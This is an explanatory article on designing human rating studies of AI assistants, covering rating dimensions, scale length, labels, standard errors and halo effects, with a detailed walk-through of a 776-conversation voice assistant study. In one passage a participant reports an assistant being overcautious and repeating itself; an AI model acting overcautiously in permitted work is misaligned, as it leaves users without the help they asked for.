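# Designing Human Preference Studies for Conversational AI: Rating Scales, Scenarios, Conversation Length and Standard Errors

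## How a conversation rating study works

A conversation rating study measures how well an AI assistant holds a conversation. Researchers recruit and pay people to take part, and assign each participant an assistant and a situation to talk about. Participants talk with the assistant, in text or aloud, and score the conversation once it is over. The researchers then average the scores for each assistant and rank the assistants by those averages. Conversation rating studies are one of two common kinds of human preference study. The other is the head-to-head comparison, in which each participant tries two assistants and says which was better.

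In a conversation rating study, participants score conversations they had themselves. Third-party raters judge someone else's conversation from a transcript or recording, and their judgments are much quicker to gather. The first of two experiments in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) collected 13,649 judgments from 455 online listeners, about 30 each. Listeners heard two agents speak the same line of a call, and then either picked the one that sounded more like a real person or picked the one they would rather talk to. But they never asked the agents for anything or had to correct them, so their choices are weak evidence of whether an agent would have been helpful.

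The method is older than today's assistants. In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) described it as one of the two most common ways to evaluate a chatbot. A person chats with the system for several minutes and then scores it on a Likert scale, a short ordered scale that they described as running from 1 to 5. They noted that the method takes a lot of labour, often fails to separate similar systems, and can be biased because the first system a person rates can influence their scores for the next.

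### Why developers run them alongside automatic tests

Automatic tests are easier to repeat, and for many purposes they are better. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or recordings with a rule for scoring the answers, and a developer can run it on each new version of a model without recruiting volunteers. Software can also score some conversations, for example by checking in the booking system whether the assistant booked the train ticket the user asked for.

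Open conversation has no such outcome to check. Roller and colleagues give the example of "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share hardly any words. A program that compares a reply with a stored reference answer will therefore give good replies low scores. The automatic measures of that period agreed poorly with human judgment, and dialogue researchers relied on human trials as their standard.

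That argument has since become somewhat weaker for text assistants. Li, Held and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, cite earlier work in which popular text benchmarks correlated above 0.8 with the votes of people who had used the models. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) They found much weaker correlations for voice. In their study, 484 paid participants spoke requests to six systems, which replied in text, and cast 7,500 votes between pairs of replies. The researchers ranked the systems by these votes and compared the ranking with the systems' results on twenty speech benchmarks. No single benchmark had a rank correlation above 0.33 with the voters' ranking. A combination of benchmark features accounted for about 30% of the variation in preferences.

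Participants most liked a plain chain of two parts, a speech recogniser (Whisper) that passed its transcript to a text model (Llama 3). GPT-4o had done better on the benchmarks, so a developer who chose by benchmark score would have shipped a system that people liked less. Li and colleagues suggest that most requests depended only on the words spoken. In a sample of 100 explanations that participants gave for their votes, they mentioned the reply's level of detail most often. Six systems are few for estimating a correlation, and each vote concerned one reply to one request.

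### One study, step by step

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) studied whole spoken conversations rather than single replies. Their design is simple, which makes each step easy to follow. They collected 776 user opinions of voice assistants to test whether benchmark scores, including scores on small selected subsets of benchmarks, agree with what users think. They published the results in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

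**Recruiting.** The 776 participants were adult native English speakers in the United States, about half men and half women. They came through Prolific, an online service that supplies paid research participants. Each person held one conversation and gave one set of ratings. Other studies have each person hold many conversations. In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026), 115 people held 1,833 text conversations, about 16 each. That requires fewer recruits and suits research into individual tastes, but one harsh rater affects about 16 conversations. Holding one conversation per person keeps the statistics simple because each set of ratings comes from a different person.

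Pay had four parts:

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base payment | $0.25 |
| Each minute of conversation | $0.25, so $2.50 for ten minutes |
| Bonus for completing the assigned task | $1.00 |
| Bonus for giving feedback | $0.25 |

A participant who talked for the full ten minutes therefore earned between $2.75 and $4.00. The per-minute rate works out at $15 an hour. Because the task bonus depended partly on how well the assistant performed, a participant assigned a poor assistant could also lose a dollar. This may have made some ratings harsher, but the study had no flat-pay group for comparison.

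**Assigning an assistant and a scenario.** Each participant talked with one of seven assistants, chosen at random. Each assistant had between 108 and 114 participants, about 111 on average. Some people score more generously or speak more clearly than others, but random assignment spreads these differences roughly evenly across the assistants, so a large gap between two average scores probably comes from the assistants. Because each participant talked with only one assistant, no one stated a preference between assistants, and the ranking is inferred from the average scores of separate groups.

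The draw also gave each participant a scenario, meaning the situation and instructions shown on screen before the conversation. Gan and colleagues planned the following mix:

- *Open chat*, 20% of conversations. The participant talks about anything at all, with no assigned goal.
- *Goal-oriented dialogue*, 40%. The participant gets a situation and a few aims. One card asked for a week of meals and exercise for weight loss, with calorie counts and a recipe for a juice. Software cannot check whether such a conversation went well.
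- *Tool-calling tasks*, 40%. The assistant must act through software, and so its success can be checked. In one of these the participant played "Alex", who has just been to a food festival and wants the assistant to post about it under a given hashtag, find other people's posts, repost one and like the rest. The accounts and posts were all simulated.

In the event 284 of the 776 conversations, about 37%, were tool-calling tasks, and the number per assistant ranged from 35 to 45.

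**Conversing.** To compare the seven assistants fairly, Gan and colleagues ran them all in the same voice-agent software, which they built on LiveKit, an open-source framework. GPT-4o-audio-preview and GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview take in and produce speech directly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral and Ultravox take in speech but, in this study, returned text, which the software passed to one of OpenAI's speech synthesisers. GPT-4o mini worked with text only, so the software used OpenAI's transcription model to turn the participant's speech into text and a speech synthesiser to voice the replies.

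Everything else was the same for every assistant, including the basic instructions, tools such as web search, and whatever else the scenario called for. The software waited for two seconds of silence before treating a participant's turn as finished. Each assistant also had instructions never to reveal which model it was, so that participants would not give a well-known brand extra points.

A shared setup isolates each model from the product around it, so the ratings describe how the model performs in the study's software. A company that sells the same model may have tuned its own software to respond faster. Participants mentioned slow responses in 23% of their critical comments, and Gan and colleagues attribute the slowness more to infrastructure than to the models themselves.

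The conversation lasted ten minutes unless participants pressed a button to stop early. The scenario stayed on the left of the screen, and indicators showed whether the assistant was listening, thinking or speaking. In tool-calling tasks, a panel on the right listed the required actions and marked them off as the assistant carried them out. Before rating the assistant, participants could therefore see which actions it had completed, such as sending a message, without relying on what it told them.

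**Rating.** Participants then scored the conversation from 1 to 6 on five rating dimensions, which are qualities that each receive a separate score:

| Dimension | What the participant judged |
|---|---|
| Overall | The experience as a whole |
| Understanding | How well the assistant grasped the participant's speech, intent and tone |
| Naturalness | How natural, conversational and suitably brief the exchange felt |
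| Response quality | Whether answers were accurate, safe, relevant and helpful |
| Task effectiveness | How successfully and efficiently the assistant helped reach the goal |

The paper reports the first score as "Overall Satisfaction", but the rating page called it "Overall Recommendation". The two labels may not produce the same scores, because a person can be satisfied with a conversation and still hesitate to recommend the assistant. Participants also had to explain their ratings in writing and could add a spoken comment.

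### The results and how to read them

The last step is to average each assistant's ratings. The table gives the mean overall and naturalness ratings that Gan and colleagues reported, each followed by its standard error.

| Assistant | Overall (1–6) | Naturalness (1–6) | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 4.982 ± 0.091 | 4.368 ± 0.117 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (speech output added) | 4.664 ± 0.111 | 4.218 ± 0.123 | 110 |
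| GPT-4o mini (speech input and output added) | 4.509 ± 0.122 | 4.132 ± 0.109 | 114 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (speech output added) | 4.211 ± 0.140 | 4.000 ± 0.129 | 109 |
| Voxtral Small 24B (speech output added) | 3.982 ± 0.135 | 3.845 ± 0.135 | 110 |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 3.685 ± 0.147 | 3.546 ± 0.129 | 108 |
| Ultravox v0.4 ToolACE 8B (speech output added) | 3.342 ± 0.156 | 3.063 ± 0.139 | 111 |

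The assistants rank in the same order in both columns, and naturalness is lower than the overall rating in every row. Surprisingly, GPT-4o mini, a text model with speech recognition and speech synthesis added, scored 0.8 of a point higher than GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, which handles audio directly. A likely reason is that the audio model's voice or language sometimes changed during the conversation. Nearly a third of the critical comments about that model mentioned this, compared with 6% for GPT-4o mini.

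Readers need four definitions to understand the ± figures. The *mean* is the sum of the ratings divided by their number, n. The *standard deviation*, s, measures how widely individual ratings spread around the mean. It is calculated by squaring each rating's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root. If five people give ratings of 3, 5, 5, 6 and 6, the mean is 5. The distances are −2, 0, 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 6, and s is the square root of 6/4, or about 1.22.

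The *standard error*, SE, describes how much the mean itself would vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants:

SE = s / √n

For the five ratings above, the standard error is 1.22 / √5, or about 0.55. It shrinks as n grows because generous and harsh ratings increasingly cancel out in the average. The standard deviation does not shrink this way, because adding participants does not make their ratings more alike.

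A *95% confidence interval* is a range around the sample mean, calculated from the standard error. For samples of this size, it runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the sample mean to 1.96 above it. If researchers repeated the study many times and computed a new interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true mean, which is the average they would get if they tested everyone in the population the participants came from.

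In the top row, GPT-4o-audio-preview has a mean of 4.98 and a standard error of 0.091 from 114 conversations. The standard deviation must therefore have been 0.091 × √114, or about 0.97. The 95% confidence interval is 4.98 ± 1.96 × 0.091, or about 4.80 to 5.16. This interval is narrow because it describes uncertainty about the group's average, but individual ratings typically differed from that average by about a point, so many participants will have given this assistant a 4 or a 6.

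The same calculation for Ultravox, in the bottom row, gives a standard deviation of about 1.64 and an interval of roughly 3.04 to 3.65. Participants disagreed much more about the weakest assistant than about the strongest, no doubt partly because the strongest has a mean close to 5, which leaves little room above it on a scale that stops at 6. Some neighbouring assistants in the middle of the table, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, have overlapping intervals, so their order may be partly due to chance.

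A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which people signed up and which assistant and scenario each of them got. The standard error is calculated as if the rest of the design were fixed, so it doesn't reflect how much the means would change with a different scenario mix or faster software. That change could be larger than the interval's width.

### What the ratings added to the benchmark scores

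Gan and colleagues also ran the seven assistants through 40 automatic tasks and averaged the results into one benchmark score between 0 and 1. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni tied at 0.575, but their overall ratings from participants differed by 0.77 points, several times either standard error. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest benchmark score and the second-highest overall rating. Voxtral scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini on the benchmark but was rated half a point lower.

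Across all seven assistants, the correlation between the benchmark and participants was 0.85. With only seven data points, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.98, so the agreement could be nearly perfect or rather weak. The Qwen3-Omni result is better evidence that the benchmark missed something, because it rests on more than 200 conversations.

Of the 741 people who left written feedback, 621 complained of something or proposed an improvement. Gan and colleagues had a language model sort these comments into categories, and 43% mentioned a robotic or unnatural way of speaking. Only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition, which automatic tests of voice models commonly measure. Participants can report faults that a benchmark's designers didn't think to test for.

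The human study was not especially expensive either. Paying all 776 participants for a full ten minutes of conversation would have cost about $2,100 to $3,100, before Prolific's fees and the labour of building the software. The automatic tests, which covered a larger set of 18 models, cost $2,400 in charges for commercial models and took about 1,520 hours of GPU time. The greater advantage of a benchmark is that its scores stay comparable over time, so a developer can test a new model next year and compare it with the old ones. This is harder with human ratings. Roller and colleagues warn that raters and their standards change over time, so researchers who test a new system usually have to retest the old ones alongside it.

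That is already becoming difficult for this table. The seven assistants date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores illustrate the method but are not a guide to choosing an assistant today. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* to developers set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the December 2024 versions of both GPT-4o audio previews. Under OpenAI's published retirement schedule, GPT-4o mini and the speech synthesiser used by five of the seven assistants are due to shut down in January 2027, and the transcription model in February.

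Voice assistants now also work differently. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, from September 2026, introduces a model that can listen and speak at the same time, so it is unclear how a rule about two seconds of silence would apply. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, came out on November 19, according to endoflife.date's *openai api models*. To add it to the table as an eighth row, a team would need new ratings of the other seven assistants, collected in the same weeks from the same pool of people. The shutdown date for the two GPT-4o audio previews has already passed. From mid-January 2027, the team could not get ratings of GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's standard service either, and the three open-weight assistants, Qwen3-Omni, Voxtral and Ultravox, would have to speak in a different voice.

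## Choosing which qualities to rate

An overall rating is often enough to choose between assistants, but it is less useful for improving one, because a low score could come from wrong answers, an unpleasant voice or a long wait. Researchers therefore often ask participants to score several qualities separately. In the voice study by Gan and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview averaged 4.74 out of 6 for understanding but only 3.69 overall, a gap of 1.05. For the other six assistants, the gap was between 0.4 and 0.7. Participants apparently felt that GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview understood them but disliked something else about it, and their complaints suggest that this was its changing voice.

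A model's rank can also depend on which quality is rated. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people to chat by text with two models side by side. Each person said which model was better overall and on four qualities. Of the 28 models, xAI's Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked second for how smoothly it adapted to the conversation but twelfth for trust, ethics and safety. A developer building a homework helper and another building a companion app could sensibly use these results to choose different models.

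Asking more questions does not always produce more information. In a pilot study, Petrova and colleagues had 514 people complete six everyday tasks, such as planning meals or finding gift ideas, and rate each conversation on 30 items. The researchers used factor analysis, a method that groups items whose scores rise and fall together. They had expected five groups, but the estimated correlation between two of them, task effectiveness and reasoning, was 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the researchers could not separate the two qualities using these ratings. They settled on four qualities and an overall verdict.

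### Definitions that people read alike

People use words such as "natural" and "efficient" in different ways, so a definition has to tell them what to look for. Researchers can test a definition by having several people rate the same conversation and measuring how well they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.48, the raters disagreed about half as much as chance would predict.

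Joko (2026), in *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, measured agreement in CRSArena-Eval, a set of 467 text conversations between people and nine chatbots that make recommendations. At least three third-party raters scored each conversation, after passing a quiz on the definitions. Their agreement on the five qualities that apply to whole conversations varied widely:

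| Quality | What raters had to decide | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | How well the assistant performed | 0.57 |
| Understanding | Whether it understood the request and tried to fulfil it | 0.50 |
| Task completion | Whether the user finally accepted a suggestion | 0.48 |
| Efficiency | Whether a suggestion matched the user's interests within three exchanges | 0.29 |
| Interest arousal | Whether it tried to interest the user in something new | 0.23 |

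Raters can usually see in a transcript whether the user accepted a suggestion, but to judge interest arousal they have to guess what would be new to a stranger. The efficiency item sets a precise limit of three exchanges, but raters still have to decide what matches someone else's interests. It was also yes-or-no, so raters could disagree completely on any borderline case.

The quiz may have improved agreement between raters. An earlier dataset rated on the same qualities had an average alpha of 0.33, against 0.44 in CRSArena-Eval. But the two datasets contain different conversations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the quiz.

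Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, found a similar pattern. They recruited 124 people to read 200 conversations about films and rate them on 18 qualities. They estimated reliability, the share of variation in scores that reflects differences between conversations rather than between raters or noise. For an average of about five ratings, reliability was 0.69 for accuracy and satisfaction, 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness.

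These figures suggest that qualities need clear definitions, but they do not apply directly to participants, because a third-party rater has to infer whether a participant found a suggestion interesting. Agreement cannot be measured when only one person rates each conversation, as in the study by Gan and colleagues. A team can still test its wording beforehand by having several people rate the same few recordings.

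Describing both ends of the scale also makes a definition clearer. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) did this in a Turing test for speech-to-speech systems, which take in speech and reply in speech. Listeners heard short recorded dialogues and judged whether the second speaker was a person or a machine. They judged the nine systems, which dated from 2024 and 2025, to be human at most 31% of the time. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

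To find out what gave the machines away, the researchers defined 18 dimensions of human-likeness:

| Group | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Meaning and language habits | Memory consistency, logical coherence, pronunciation accuracy, switching between languages, imprecise wording, fillers such as "um", metaphor and implied meaning |
| Vocal delivery | Rhythm, intonation, stress, non-verbal sounds |
| Physical traces in the voice | Breath and mouth noises, unsteady pronunciation, accent |
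| Persona | Excessive agreement, writing-style expression |
| Emotion | Emotion in the words, emotion in the voice |

Each definition describes a machine-like and a human-like version of the quality. For rhythm, the machine-like version has either no pauses or mechanical ones, and the human-like version varies in speed and sometimes hesitates. A score of 3 out of 5 means the rater leans neither way or has too little evidence. The systems came close to people on memory and logical coherence but fell well short on rhythm, stress and emotion. Their developers would have learned much less from a single naturalness score.

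Eighteen dimensions are too many for participants who have just finished a ten-minute conversation. Li, Gao and colleagues used 36 graduate students in artificial intelligence, who first practised on trial recordings and then rated dialogues of about a minute or less. Even so, three experts later revised 29% of the scores, by about two points on average. The experts knew which speakers were machines, which may have influenced their corrections. Human-likeness is also a different goal from satisfaction. In the customer-service experiments described earlier, people did not always prefer to talk to the more human-sounding agent.

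### Items that ask several things at once

Gan and colleagues combined separate qualities in two of their definitions. Their naturalness item also covered concision, and their response quality item covered accuracy, safety, relevance and helpfulness. Survey researchers call such questions double-barrelled. Each participant has to decide how to weigh the parts, and readers cannot tell from the score how they were weighed.

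Developers can't tell from a naturalness score alone what they need to fix. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Omni had nearly the same average for naturalness, 4.13 and 4.00. But GPT-4o mini had the highest share of critical comments about robotic speech (51%), and Qwen3-Omni had the highest share about long-winded answers (27%). GPT-4o mini's developer might need a better speech synthesiser, while Qwen3-Omni's might only need to instruct the model to answer briefly.

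Concision is a further problem because an answer can be too short or too long. A participant who wanted more detail and one who wanted less could both give a lower naturalness score. A separate question about length, with "about right" as the midpoint, would distinguish the two complaints.

A low response quality score is similarly hard to interpret, because an assistant might give accurate facts that don't answer the question, or a relevant meal plan with invented calorie counts. Few participants can check a calorie count while talking, so their accuracy ratings may often reflect how confident the assistant sounded. Safety may not come up at all. Petrova and colleagues found that 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% on the overall verdict. They suggest that the models may have been equally safe, or that ordinary conversation gives people too little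 to judge safety by. To measure safety, a study would need scenarios in which an assistant could plausibly do something unsafe.

### How the scores move together

Gan and colleagues calculated the correlations among their five dimensions twice, first using the individual ratings from all 776 conversations and then using the seven assistants' averages.

| Dimension | Correlation with overall, 776 conversations | Correlation with overall, 7 assistants |
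|---|---|---|
| Task effectiveness | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Response quality | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Understanding | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Naturalness | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The conversation-level figures describe individual experiences. A correlation of 0.78 means people who rated task effectiveness highly usually gave a high overall score too, but there were many exceptions.

The assistant-level figures are higher because averaging cancels out most individual differences, such as one participant's dislike of long answers or another's difficult task. The differences between assistants remain, and a more capable assistant tends to be better at most things. Every pair of dimensions correlates above 0.94 at this level, so ranking the seven assistants by a different dimension would change little. With seven data points, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.69 to 0.99, so the order of the figures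 in the right-hand column means almost nothing.

Some of the conversation-level correlation probably comes from the *halo effect*, in which a general impression colours every score. A participant who enjoys an assistant's voice may also rate its answers as more accurate, without having checked them. A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose each score is the sum of a general impression, G, and a separate judgment about one quality, S. If the separate judgments are unrelated to each other and to the general impression, and vary by the same amount, the correlation between two scores is:

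r = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(S))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the general impression accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, the scores correlate at 0.6 even though the separate judgments are uncorrelated.

Müller and colleagues think this happened in their study. Satisfaction, trust, intention to use the system and intention to buy what it recommended formed one tight cluster, and accuracy, usefulness and ease of use belonged to another. The main clusters were also closely related. However, good qualities can also occur together in reality, since a system that understands a request is more likely to recommend a suitable film. Correlations alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

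A more specific reason to suspect a halo effect in the voice study is that participants in open chat also had to rate how well the assistant helped them achieve their goals, even though they had no assigned goal. Some will have had their own goal, but others probably fell back on their general impression. A "not applicable" option would have avoided this.

Gan and colleagues conclude that response quality and task effectiveness drive satisfaction. That is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. Satisfaction may have raised the other scores through the halo effect, or a third factor, such as a participant's generosity or a task's difficulty, may have affected all the scores. The task bonus could also have tied satisfaction more closely to task effectiveness than in ordinary use.

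An experiment could test the causal claim by changing one quality at a time. For example, researchers could give all participants the same model, but give a randomly chosen half a better speech synthesiser, and measure how much higher that half's overall ratings are.

The dimension with the weakest correlation with the overall score can still be more informative than others. A regression calculated from the published correlations predicts the overall score from the other four dimensions together. Each dimension's weight is the predicted change in the overall score, in standard deviations, when that dimension rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The weights are about 0.37 for task effectiveness, 0.26 for response quality, 0.20 for naturalness and 0.14 for understanding. Naturalness has a larger weight than understanding, despite its weaker correlation, because it overlaps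 less with the other dimensions. A team shortening this questionnaire would lose the least information about overall satisfaction by dropping understanding.

### Why the complaints were mostly about style

The written comments seem to conflict with these correlations. Of the 621 critical comments, 43% mentioned robotic speech, 19% a stilted conversation and 17% long-winded answers, and 352 (56.7%) mentioned at least one of these. (Gan and colleagues also give a figure of 78.9%, but this is the sum of the three totals, which counts some comments more than once.) Yet naturalness, the dimension closest to these complaints, had the weakest correlation with overall satisfaction.

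The most likely explanation is that these faults were common but mild. The number of people who mention a fault is a poor measure of how much it bothered them, and many of the 621 comments came from people who were mostly satisfied. One participant gave naturalness a 4 because the assistant "felt a little monotone and robotic". The rating page also included an instruction to be critical, which may have encouraged participants to mention small faults.

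Differences between the assistants support this explanation. Participants complained about robotic speech almost as often for GPT-4o-audio-preview, which had the highest overall rating (40% of critical comments), as for Ultravox, which had the lowest (45%). Ultravox stood out more for failing to do what participants asked. They reported failures to carry out a task in 40% of critical comments about it, compared with 24% across all assistants, and misunderstandings of what they wanted in 33%, compared with 13%.

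The comments and the ratings may also classify the same fault differently. One participant lowered the task effectiveness score, not naturalness, because the assistant was overcautious and "kept repeating herself", but Gan and colleagues list that comment under stilted conversation. A language model, GPT-5.2, created the 25 categories and sorted the comments into them, so the percentages depend partly on how it defined the categories.

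It is also possible that naturalness matters more than the correlation suggests because people rate it less consistently. Random variation in a score weakens its correlation with everything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If naturalness scores were about two-thirds as reliable as task effectiveness scores, both dimensions could have the same true correlation with satisfaction and still produce the observed correlations of 0.63 for naturalness and 0.78 for task effectiveness. Gan and colleagues collected only one set of ratings per conversation, so there is no way to check this. Humanness ratings had low reliability in the study by Müller and colleagues, which makes this explanation credible, although the raters in that study only read transcripts.

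A lack of variation in the naturalness scores, which would have kept them from correlating strongly with anything, is a less convincing explanation. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for naturalness, almost the same as the 1.5 for task effectiveness.

### Counting behaviours instead of scoring qualities

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting specific behaviours. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) developed one such method, ABC-Eval, in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. They collected 400 text conversations between students and four chatbots of the time. Third-party raters then checked every chatbot reply for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself, ignoring the user or getting a fact wrong. The raters first practised on three conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes.

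Finch and colleagues compared this method with ratings of whole conversations, ratings of each reply and side-by-side comparisons. Raters agreed better on most behaviours than on most ratings. The counts also distinguished the chatbots better. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the rate of self-contradiction differed significantly in five of the six pairs of chatbots. Whole-conversation ratings of consistency differed significantly in two pairs, and ratings of overall quality in only one. The rate of insulting replies did not differ significantly in any pair because such replies almost never occurred.

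The whole-conversation ratings also overlapped heavily, as in the later studies. When Finch and colleagues used a few of them to predict overall quality, adding the rest improved the predictions little. The behaviour counts added more separate information, but the final set took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to collect, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight qualities. Finch and colleagues therefore recommended ratings for measuring overall quality and behaviour counts for finding particular strengths and weaknesses.

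The following year, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) used the nine most informative behaviours as a benchmark for automatic detection. Automatic detection could remove much of the cost, but a team would need to check it against human judgments of its own conversations.

The original list suits the chatbots of its day, whose replies violated common sense 15–20% of the time. Errors that have since become rare will no longer help tell assistants apart. For a voice assistant, more useful measures might include words per reply, seconds of delay before each reply and the number of times the voice or language changes. Software can record the first two without raters.

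### A procedure for choosing dimensions

A study of ordinary users rarely needs more than three or four rated dimensions. The following steps are one way to choose them.

1. **Start from the decision.** Write down what the team will do with the results. If it is choosing which assistant to release, the main question should be about overall satisfaction, or about whether the participant would use the assistant again. If it is choosing between two voices for the same assistant, the main question should be about the voice.

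2. **Add a dimension only if a low score would lead to a different action.** A low score for voice quality might lead to a new speech synthesiser, and a low score for task effectiveness to work on the model or its tools. If two low scores would lead to the same action, one question is enough.

3. **Check that participants can judge it.** They know whether an answer was useful to them. They often don't know whether it was accurate, so that question is better left to experts or to an automatic test. Use software for anything it can measure directly, such as delay.

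4. **Ask about one thing at a time.** The naturalness item in the voice study could become two questions, one about how natural the voice sounded and one about whether the answers were too short, about right or too long. Describe both ends of each scale in words, and let participants say that a question did not apply.

5. **Pilot the questions.** Ask a few people to explain each question in their own words, and have several people rate the same recordings. Rewrite questions on which they disagree for no good reason. If two questions always get nearly the same score, merge them or drop one. Keep a box for written comments.

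6. **Name one primary dimension before collecting any data.** Record its exact wording and the assistants it will compare. With five dimensions, chance has five opportunities to produce a significant difference, and a team that chooses its main result afterwards can easily pick a lucky one. If only a secondary dimension shows a difference, report it as something to test in the next study.

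## Designing the rating scale

After choosing a quality to rate, a team has to decide how many points the scale will have, whether one of them will be neutral, and what the labels will say. Gan and colleagues gave participants a six-point scale and detailed instructions on how to use it. A different scale or different instructions could have produced different averages for the same conversations.

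### How many points to offer

A scale with two or three points forces people with quite different opinions to give the same answer. Adding points helps until people can no longer tell neighbouring points apart. Researchers usually look for that limit by measuring reliability, which here means how well the scores distinguish one person from another.

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven different scales, and 129 of them repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. Correlations between the two sets of answers were lowest, at 0.86 to 0.89, on scales with two to four points. The differences among scales with five to eleven points were not statistically significant.

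Because everyone used all eleven scales in one questionnaire, they may have repeated their earlier answers. Leonard Simms and colleagues at the University at Buffalo reduced this problem by randomly assigning 1,358 students to groups that each used at most two formats. In *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019), they reported that a personality questionnaire was less precise with two to five options than with six, and that using more than six did not make it more precise. The number of options did not have the same effect on how well the scores predicted other measures.

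Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of 893 and 1,213 people in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (2024). Shorter scales again looked less reliable, but the difference disappeared when the researchers used a reliability measure designed for ordered categories. They saw little reason to prefer five, six or seven points.

The largest recent experiment is more favourable to fine scales. In *How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026), 3,434 Taiwanese school students answered 60 questions about career interests. The study compared ten response formats, ranging from a five-point scale to a slider, a line on which students could mark any position. Reliability rose quickly up to seven or eight points and more slowly after that.

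| Format | Preston and Colman: correlation between first and second answers | Yang and colleagues: average reliability for six interests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 7 points | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 9 points | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| 11 points | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 101 points | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Slider | not tested | 0.88 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier studies underrated sliders by grouping answers into categories before analysing them. But slider ratings may also reflect habits, such as always dragging the marker to the far end, which can raise reliability estimates without making the ratings more precise. Different classes also used different formats, so some of the variation may come from the students rather than the formats.

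A finer scale helps a preference study only slightly, because the team wants an average over a hundred or so people rather than a precise score for each one. Rounding opinions to the nearest point adds about w²/12 to the variance of the ratings, where w is the width of one step. On a six-point scale w is 1, so rounding adds about 0.08. The naturalness ratings in the voice study had a variance of about 1.96, of which rounding accounts for only 4%. Even a perfect slider would therefore reduce the number of participants needed by only four or five per assistant. Using three points over the same range would double w, and the study would need roughly 13% more participants to reach the same standard error.

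Six or seven points are therefore a sensible default.

### Whether to include a middle option

A scale with an odd number of points has a neutral option in the middle, and one with an even number makes everyone lean one way. In the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), Simms prefers an even number, arguing that people often pick the middle because they are unsure, don't care or want to finish, which "adds noise, not signal".

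Other researchers argue that a scale needs a middle option because people with a truly neutral opinion will otherwise pick a point next to the middle. *Psychometric evaluation and comparison of three questionnaire versions measuring "Positive Health"* (2026) describes both positions. It compared five- and six-option versions of a health questionnaire among older adults in Germany, and found no clear tendency to favour the middle option in the five-option version.

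The voice study used a scale from 1 to 6, which has no middle option. The instructions described both 3 and 4 as typical performance, so a participant with a neutral opinion had to pick one more or less at random. That adds a little noise but should not favour any assistant. Simms worries most about people who have no opinion, and a separate "don't know" or "not applicable" box suits them better than a midpoint.

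### Labels on every point or only at the ends

Some rating scales label only the end points, for example "very poor" and "very good", while others label every point. According to the review *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality*, most studies find that labelling every point makes answers more reliable, although a few find the reverse. Full labels take longer to read, and they make people less likely to choose the extremes and more likely to agree with whatever statement they are rating. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* also describes a general consensus in favour of full labels.

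Labelling every point is practical on a six-point scale but hardly possible on a 101-point scale. For a question about satisfaction with the conversation, the labels could be "very dissatisfied", "dissatisfied", "slightly dissatisfied", "slightly satisfied", "satisfied" and "very satisfied". These labels describe the participant's own experience and require no knowledge of other assistants.

Clear instructions can help too. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) uses ratings of computer-written restaurant descriptions that researchers had collected twice. Raters agreed more when the instructions were more detailed.

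### What happens when participants are told to be critical

Gan and colleagues went further than labelling the points. Under the heading "Be Critical in Your Evaluation", they told participants that most voice assistants were good but imperfect, and gave this guidance:

| Score | Meaning given to participants |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Faults serious enough to leave the participant frustrated or unable to use the assistant |
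| 3–4 | What a typical assistant manages: it works but could clearly be better |
| 5–6 | Unusually good, enough to impress the participant |

They also asked participants to reserve 6 for "truly outstanding experiences" and told them that most ratings should be between 2 and 5, presumably to stop satisfied participants from giving everything a 6. If most people give the top score, the averages bunch together and a better assistant has little room to score higher.

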